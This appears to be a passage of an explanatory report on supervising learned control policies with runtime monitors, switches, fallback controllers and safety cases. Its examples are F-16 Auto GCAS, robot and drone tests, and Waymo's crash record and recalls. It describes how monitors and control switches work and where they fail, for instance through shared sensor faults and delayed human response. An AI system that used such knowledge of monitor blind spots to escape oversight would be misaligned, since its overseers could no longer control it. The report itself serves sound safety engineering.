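Larger disturbances leave the policy less room to operate. With D = 0.5, the worst disturbance can hold the machine at about 1.67 even while the fallback is in control, so the policy might never get control back.

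An error in the plant model is more dangerous, because the switch gives no sign of it. The factor of 1.3 considered earlier lowers the point of no return to 3.33, so the switch would hand over control exactly where the fallback can no longer help. The right switching point for that plant is about 1.79.

The switch also needs a margin for sensing errors. If the reading of x can be off by 0.1, the switch must act at a reading of 3.23.

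### Correcting a command instead of replacing the policy

A switch based only on the state often takes over unnecessarily. At x = 4, for example, the two-ReLU policy already gives the strongest inward push, so there is no reason to override it. Checking the proposed command avoids these unnecessary takeovers. Any push below 0.2 there keeps the next state below 5, so the switch only has to reject stronger outward pushes.

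In reinforcement learning, a shield is a check that keeps a policy from taking unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two kinds. One gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, and the other replaces the policy's chosen action if that action is unsafe.

A filter can also make the smallest correction that keeps the machine safe. Suppose |x| must stay at or below 4.9. If the policy outputs a push of 1 at x = 4, the filter reduces it to 0.1, whereas the fallback would apply −1. Hobbs and colleagues report that such filters intervene more smoothly than a hard switch, which can wear out motors and jolt passengers. But these filters need more computation and somewhat more distance from the limit.

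Finding the states from which a machine can recover is the difficult part when the machine has many state variables. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) explains that the computation needed to build a shield in advance grows exponentially with the number of state and action variables. It proposes computing the risk of the next few actions while the machine carries out the current one. This shield blocks actions whose risk is too high, so it limits the probability of an accident but doesn't rule one out.

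Another way is to simulate the fallback from the current state and check that it reaches a state known to be safe without breaking a limit on the way. This takes a single simulated run, and the size of the policy doesn't affect the check. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that longer simulations are more sensitive to noise and modelling errors.

### Aircraft, robots and traffic lights

The best-documented system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters, protects human pilots. It predicts whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground and, if so, rolls the wings level and pulls up. According to Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, testing up to 2010 included 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By the rule of three, this puts the failure rate below about 0.18% in conditions like those of the tests. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*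 reports 12 saves in service, involving 13 pilots, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests from September 2024 in which a modified F-16 flew with a filter that mixes the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. The filter keeps checking whether the aircraft could still make this turn without breaking a limit, and gives the backup more weight as the margin shrinks. The pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The aircraft completed all 14 tests and stayed within its altitude and position limits, but it slightly exceeded the g-limit because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than they do in the model.

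The filter's drawbacks were that it began to intervene relatively far above the altitude floor and that the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against a limit. Singletary and colleagues designed the filter to supervise AI pilots too, but in these flights they tested it only with a human.

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) supervised learned policies on real hardware. One network, with 769 weights, balanced a pendulum. They computed a region from which a simple linear controller could recover the pendulum, and a switch handed control to that controller when the pendulum left the region. The network regained control only once the pendulum was much closer to upright, so that control would not switch rapidly back and forth. In a test with a hard push, the linear controller recovered the pendulum and the network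 then resumed control.

Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting the state one step ahead, which they left out because timing was tight. In the small plant, leaving it out would be like letting the policy act until |x| reaches 5. One outward push at 4.9 would then take |x| to 6.88, where the fallback could no longer help. The researchers relied on their computed region being much smaller than the true one, and saw no such failure in their experiments.

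Their second machine was a wheeled rover that drove along a corridor. Its safety mechanism limited the speed near obstacles and stopped the rover when one was very close. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the mechanism issued a stop command within 100 milliseconds. When the researchers doubled the network's speed commands to imitate a cyberattack, the mechanism slowed the rover at several points, and the rover still finished the course.

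Interventions can be short. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reports tests in which a robot had to stay within one metre of its path. A fallback took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot always stayed within that limit.

In an earlier experiment, the fallback ended the mission. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a drone that could cut its motors and open a parachute. Without this option, wind blew the drone out of its permitted airspace in about a quarter of flights. They used reinforcement learning to train a switch that decided when to open the parachute, with a large penalty for leaving the airspace and a smaller one for opening the parachute. At first the switch opened the parachute on every flight, so they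 restarted training from recorded flights in which a simpler rule opened it within a fixed distance of the boundary. The trained switch then balanced staying in the airspace and finishing the flight better than the simpler rule did.

Lazarus and colleagues limited their switch to a weighted sum of a few quantities, such as speed, wind and distance to the boundary, because a deep network would have added another component that is hard to verify. Their evidence that the switch works comes from simulated flights, not from a proof.

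The clearest figures on cost come from a simulation of traffic lights by Wheatman, Chen and colleagues, in *RADICS*. The fallback changed the lights on a fixed timer. One version of the switch reacted when average speed fell too low, and the other also ran simulations to predict such a fall. The table gives average speeds in metres per second:

| Controller | Normal traffic | Unusual traffic | Normal traffic again | Whole run |
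|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback alone | 5.61 | 5.90 | 5.63 | 5.65 |
| Learned policy alone | 6.23 | 3.42 | 5.47 | 5.53 |
| Both, switch reacts | 6.23 | 4.66 | 5.64 | 5.76 |
| Both, switch also predicts | 6.23 | 5.06 | 5.91 | 5.94 |

The best combination was 5% faster than the fallback over the whole run, but 14% slower in the unusual traffic, because the policy had already caused congestion before the switch acted. The unusual traffic had fewer cars on most roads, so a designer would have had little reason to expect the policy to fail there. The overall gain also depends on how common such traffic is. If it had lasted for most of the run, the fallback alone would have been faster.

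### When there is nowhere safe to retreat to

A fallback needs a state in which the machine can safely stay. A rover can stop. Hobbs and colleagues note that an aeroplane, which cannot stop in flight, can circle, and that a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit.

A kitchen robot holding a hot pan may have no simple, safe fallback when the monitor raises an alarm. If it freezes, it keeps holding the pan over whatever is underneath, and if it lets go, the contents spill. It could put the pan down, but it would first have to find a free, heat-resistant surface and move there without hitting anyone. A fallback that could do this would need much of the learned policy's skill and would be about as hard to verify. The developer could instead allow the robot to lift a pan only when a clear place to set it down is within reach, which would make the robot safer but less useful.

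A car in fast traffic has a similar problem. At 30 metres per second, a car braking at 6 metres per second squared takes five seconds and 75 metres to stop, and is then stationary in a lane where others are driving at full speed. Pulling over is safer, but the car needs a gap and must perceive the traffic correctly. Wheatman and colleagues state that their method works only if no single decision can cause total failure, and think this probably rules out self-driving cars. That may not hold for a car with plenty of space around it, but in dense traffic the states from which a simple fallback is certain to succeed may be so few that the policy would hardly ever be in control.

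### When the switch sees what the policy sees

The proof for the small plant covers every possible policy but not a faulty sensor. If x is 4.5 and the sensor reads 2, the switch leaves the policy in control. In a car, a network that fails to detect a pedestrian can give the policy, the switch and the fallback the same wrong information.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that duplicating a component gives little protection against such shared faults, and that using different algorithms or kinds of sensor helps more. Nesti and colleagues followed this approach on the rover. Its switch and fallback used only LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, and no camera images or learned components. Distance readings are enough for avoiding walls and boxes, but they don't show that a pan is hot or a glass is fragile, so a household robot would still need a learned perception system for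 many of its safety rules.

### Needless takeovers

How much a false alarm matters depends on the fallback. In the previous section's example, a monitor caught 90 of 100 failing runs and wrongly flagged 495 successful ones. If every alarm opened a parachute, the operator would lose 495 good flights to save 90. If each alarm only slowed a robot for a second, the same monitor might be worth having.

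People may also switch off a system that interferes too often. Hobbs and colleagues report that during the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch it off. The developers therefore ranked preventing collisions below doing no harm and not interfering. They had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, they decided that a recovery does not count as a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late.

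The rover's designers made a similar compromise when they kept its safety zones narrow at the sides. Wider zones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor only two metres across.

### Handing over to a person

If there is no automatic fallback, the system can call a person, who can handle many situations that no simple controller can. This works only if the person has time to notice the alarm, understand the situation and act.

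In the small plant, each full outward push multiplies x + 5 by 1.2. If the policy keeps pushing while the person reacts, the alarm has to come earlier to keep |x| below 5:

| Extra steps before the person acts | Alarm must come at |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 1.94 |
| 2 | 0.79 |
| 3 | no safe value |

With a delay of three steps, the policy can't safely be in control even at zero.

There can be little time to respond to an alarm. Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident in May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic voice warned him, and his instructor called him three times by radio, but he could not respond. Auto GCAS then pulled the aircraft out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

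When a machine has a safe fallback, it can switch to that first and involve a person afterwards. The rover stops by itself, and an operator then decides whether the network may drive again. A minute's delay in that decision does no harm, because the rover has already stopped.

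## What has to be shown before an opaque policy is deployed?

Before a machine operates unsupervised, someone has to decide whether the proofs, test runs, monitor and fallback together justify it. The reasons for that decision are set out in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for stated operating conditions. The argument divides one broad claim into narrower ones, until a proof, measurement or test can support each one. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) assigns assurance methods to development, testing and operation, and treats the results of all of them as possible evidence for a safety case.

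For the small plant with its switch, the broad claim is that x never reaches 5 or −5. The proof supports this claim, but its assumptions need evidence of their own:

| What the proof assumes | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The machine starts between −5 and 5 | A check before every start |
| The plant's factor is no more than 1.2 | Measurements with the heaviest load and the most wear allowed |
| The motor delivers the fallback's pushes and never exceeds 1 in either direction | Tests of the motor |
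| The switch reads x correctly | Comparison with a second, independent sensor |
| The switch acts at every step | Timing tests on the machine's own computer |

The network does not appear in the table because the proof holds for any policy. A household robot without such a switch would need a safety case based on the policy's own test results. That safety case would have to include the claim that the test conditions resemble the homes where the robot will work, which is much harder to support than a claim about a motor.

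Assumptions can also stop being true after deployment. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose monitoring each assumption during operation. In their example, a neural network controls an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. A closed-loop proof showed that the vehicle would keep to the pipeline and avoid obstacles as long as it responded to commands roughly as the model predicted and its perception errors stayed within limits. A strong current could violate the first assumption, and murky water could violate the second.

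Each monitor would output a confidence that its assumption holds, and a formula would combine these confidences. Suppose four assumptions matter at some moment and the confidence in each is 90%. Multiplying gives 66% for all four together, but this is correct only if the assumptions fail independently, and murky water can make several fail at once. Without knowing how the failures coincide, the combined confidence could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. The vehicle may do well even when an assumption is false, so a low figure does not mean that it is about to fail. Ruchkin and colleagues presented this as a plan, with the case studies still to come.

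### Testing the parts together

Testing the policy, the monitor and the fallback separately is not enough, because each part changes the situations the others face. Suppose a policy gets into trouble in one run in 1,000, the monitor always notices, and the fallback failed in one in 100 of its tests. Multiplying the two rates suggests one accident in 100,000 runs. But in use, the fallback takes over only after something has gone wrong, so if its tests began in ordinary situations, they are a poor guide to how often it will fail. If it fails in a quarter of the situations where it takes over, there will be one accident in 4,000 runs. The traffic-light simulation had this problem. In unusual traffic, the timer did better on its own than when it took over from a policy that had already caused congestion.

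The monitor's threshold matters too, because it determines how often the fallback is in control. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) proposes using analysis before deployment to set such thresholds. The paper simulates an aircraft that taxis by camera, starting from many positions and headings, and records how far it strays from the centre line. Almost no runs stayed within 30 feet of the line. About half stayed within 40 feet, and runs that started to the left of the line did better than those that started to the right. A very wide limit would let every run pass, including runs in which the aircraft left the runway.

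A monitor that used the 40-foot limit would therefore switch to the fallback in about half of such runs, so the safety case would depend as much on the fallback as on the network. Changing the threshold or any of the three parts means repeating the combined tests.

### From shadow mode to limited release

Developers can deploy a policy in stages. In shadow mode, the policy runs on the real machine and receives real sensor readings, but a person or an older controller steers while the computer records what the policy would have done. This can reveal software that responds too slowly, scenes unlike the training data, and moments when the policy's choice differs sharply from the driver's. The policy puts nobody at risk in this mode, so a company can collect a lot of this data.

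However, the policy's commands are not applied in shadow mode, so the test doesn't show their effects. Suppose the hand-written controller u = −0.5x is steering the small plant while a policy that computes u = −0.15x runs in shadow mode. If the policy were in control, the next state would be 1.2x − 0.15x = 1.05x. The distance from zero would grow by 5% at every step, and a run that started at 0.1 would pass 5 after 81 steps. But the hand-written controller keeps x close to zero, and as long as x stays between −0.1 and 0.1, the two commands never differ by more than 0.035, which is 3.5% of the strongest push. An engineer comparing them could easily conclude that the policy and the controller are equivalent.

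Disagreement with the driver is also hard to interpret. A policy that would have braked earlier than the driver may be wrong, or it may be more careful. To find out what would have happened if the policy had been driving, the developer has to simulate it, including how other people would have reacted.

In supervised trials, the policy acts while a person stands ready to take over. Its actions now affect its later inputs, so errors can build up as they would in use, but the supervisor's interventions prevent some of the consequences from being seen. If a safety driver brakes, nobody sees whether the car would have stopped by itself. Any accident rate measured in these trials therefore reflects the policy and the supervisor together. Supervisors also get tired, and the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) notes in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that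 the monotony of supervising partly automated cars can lead to lapses in attention.

In a limited release, the policy operates without a supervisor in a few places, at restricted speeds or only in good weather. The results now show how the whole system performs, including its monitor and fallback, but failures also have real consequences. A small fleet may take years to encounter a rare danger, and its record provides no evidence about the conditions that the company excluded. Each new city, season or type of road therefore needs its own evidence.

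### Noticing a fall in performance

A monitor that judges single runs can miss a gradual decline across many of them, for example as a gripper wears out. A cumulative-sum test looks for such a change. Suppose a robot has been succeeding in 95% of its runs, and its owner wants to know if the rate falls to 85%. The test keeps a running total S, which starts at zero and changes after each run:

- After a failure, add ln(0.15/0.05) = 1.10.
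- After a success, add ln(0.85/0.95) = −0.11.
- If S is now below zero, set it back to zero.

The ratio in each logarithm is the probability of the result at the lower success rate divided by its probability at the higher one. A failure is three times as probable at an 85% success rate as at 95%, so it raises S sharply, while a success lowers S slightly. The alarm sounds when S reaches 4, which can happen after four failures if there are no more than three successes among them.

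At a success rate of 85%, the average change per run is

0.15 × 1.099 − 0.85 × 0.111 = 0.070,

and 4/0.070 is about 57 runs. This is a rough estimate. The exact average for a total that starts at zero is nearer 50 runs, because S cannot fall below zero. By then, the robot will have failed seven or eight times.

While the robot still succeeds in 95% of runs, the average change in S is negative, so S keeps returning to zero and a false alarm occurs about once in 1,500 runs. Raising the threshold to 6 makes false alarms rarer than one in 10,000 runs, but detecting the fall to 85% takes nearly 80 runs.

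The test is much slower to detect smaller changes. If success falls only to 92%, S still declines on average, and the alarm takes about 250 runs. Rare failures require far more runs. For a test designed to detect a rise from one failure in 10,000 runs to two, the same rough division gives about 100,000 runs. A large fleet might complete these in a few days, but a hospital with three robots would take too long. Someone must also record correctly whether each run succeeded, and the calculation assumes that runs are independent.

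### What authorities and standards ask for

Much of the US oversight of driverless cars takes place after release. According to IIHS, California has required companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report crashes since 2014, and the federal road-safety agency NHTSA has required similar reports since 2021. Companies do not have to report their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for most of them. When a manufacturer finds a safety defect, it files a recall report with NHTSA, and for a driverless car the remedy is often a software update.

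Standards for ordinary safety-critical software, such as DO-178C for aircraft and ISO 26262 for cars, require rigorous verification. In 2022, He, Schumann and Yu described the corresponding standards for AI components as still under development. UL 4600, a US standard from 2020 for autonomous products, centres on a safety case, which is an argument for safety backed by evidence. It sets no maximum failure rate, so meeting it doesn't show that a policy's failure rate is below a given figure. ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and also calls for such an argument.

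The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, but not more autonomous ones. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane keeping and requires a driver who can take over when the system signals. Such a requirement makes a person the fallback, which raises the reaction-time problem described in the previous section.

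### One fleet's crash record

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had recorded 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below follow from its published percentages and differences:

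| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

Three crashes is a small count, but even the upper end of its 95% confidence range, 8.8 crashes, would be about 85% below the human figure, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference.

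The record is weaker evidence about deaths alone. At the 2013 US rate used earlier, human drivers would have had about three deaths over this distance, too few to tell safer driving from chance. CleanTechnica's *why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025) argues that proving safety across many environments will take billions of miles in a wider range of settings. The total also combines different software versions used over several years, and it reflects the whole service, including sensors, maps and remote staff, rather than a single network.

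The accuracy of a comparison like this depends on how closely the human figures match the conditions the cars drive in. Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but has no data to adjust for the time of day. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes because people don't report about 32% of them to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

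A less obvious problem is that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are now driven without a passenger, as Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who can be hurt, so a taxi that was just as likely to crash would still cause fewer injuries. This can explain only part of the gap, because airbag crashes depend less on how many people are on board, and they fell by the same 82%.

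Critics also disagree about which human drivers make a fair comparison. The average includes people who are drunk or tired, whereas a robotaxi may replace a professional driver. The group Impact NYC claimed that Waymo had a higher rate of serious crashes than New York's existing for-hire fleet, but Miller rejects this in his newsletter *Changing Lanes*. Waymo points out that no public data give crash rates and mileage for taxi or ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of outcomes. Sober, attentive drivers can't be used for comparison either, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

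The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* defends the claim in its title, but acknowledges that only Waymo's own researchers had done some of the analyses. IIHS has since published an independent study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged which of the rest a person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, a rate per mile 68% lower than that of human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

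Waymo's rate for all reportable crashes was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS concludes that the cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Its study also relied on Waymo's own mileage figures, which the company publishes voluntarily.

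Together, the two analyses are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people per mile than human drivers in the areas where the cars operated. Waymo says it uses a safety case before each release to decide whether the cars are safe enough, and does not treat the crash comparison as proof that they are. It says it uses the crash record afterwards to check whether the process worked.

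### What the crash record left out

Waymo's recalls concern faults that hardly show up in its crash figures. The defect described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) was that a car stopped for a school bus could set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo said it had updated every affected car by November 2025. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Coglianese reports in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) that most of the incidents happened after the update was supposed to be complete.

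Freeways posed a similar problem. Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. The human figures in its crash comparison exclude freeways, so they could give no warning of what followed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the events up to June, while Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, cover the autumn:

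| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again. |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updated the software on all affected cars. Freeway driving resumed from 25 June. |
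| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents involved closed lanes. On 6 November Waymo issued another update. |
| 9 November | Three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones. |

California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the new recall covers the closed-lane incidents, that there were no known collisions or injuries beforehand, and that Waymo was still working on a remedy.

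The 13 incidents before the June update happened on only three days, as one would expect if many cars with the same software met the same badly marked closure. The incidents were therefore far from independent. A long period without incidents is weak evidence that a fault has been fixed, because the kind of closure that triggers it may not have occurred. NHTSA's report on the June recall doesn't include the number of construction zones the cars handled correctly, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate to compare with that of human drivers.

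Waymo's June update was meant to make the software better at recognizing construction zones and to stop it from giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The update may have fixed the situations Waymo knew about, but cars entered closed lanes again within months. A safety case for freeways would have needed evidence from many kinds of closure, including ones unlike those that prompted the update.

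A company can also narrow the operating conditions while it looks for a remedy. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a recall in May over a fault that meant a car on a faster road might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall lists tighter weather limits and updated maps as the interim remedy. Such limits can work before anyone has found the fault in the software, but only if the operator can tell when a car is about to leave the permitted conditions. A company can reliably keep its cars off freeways because they are marked on a map, but to keep cars out of floods, someone has to find out which roads are under water before a car gets there.
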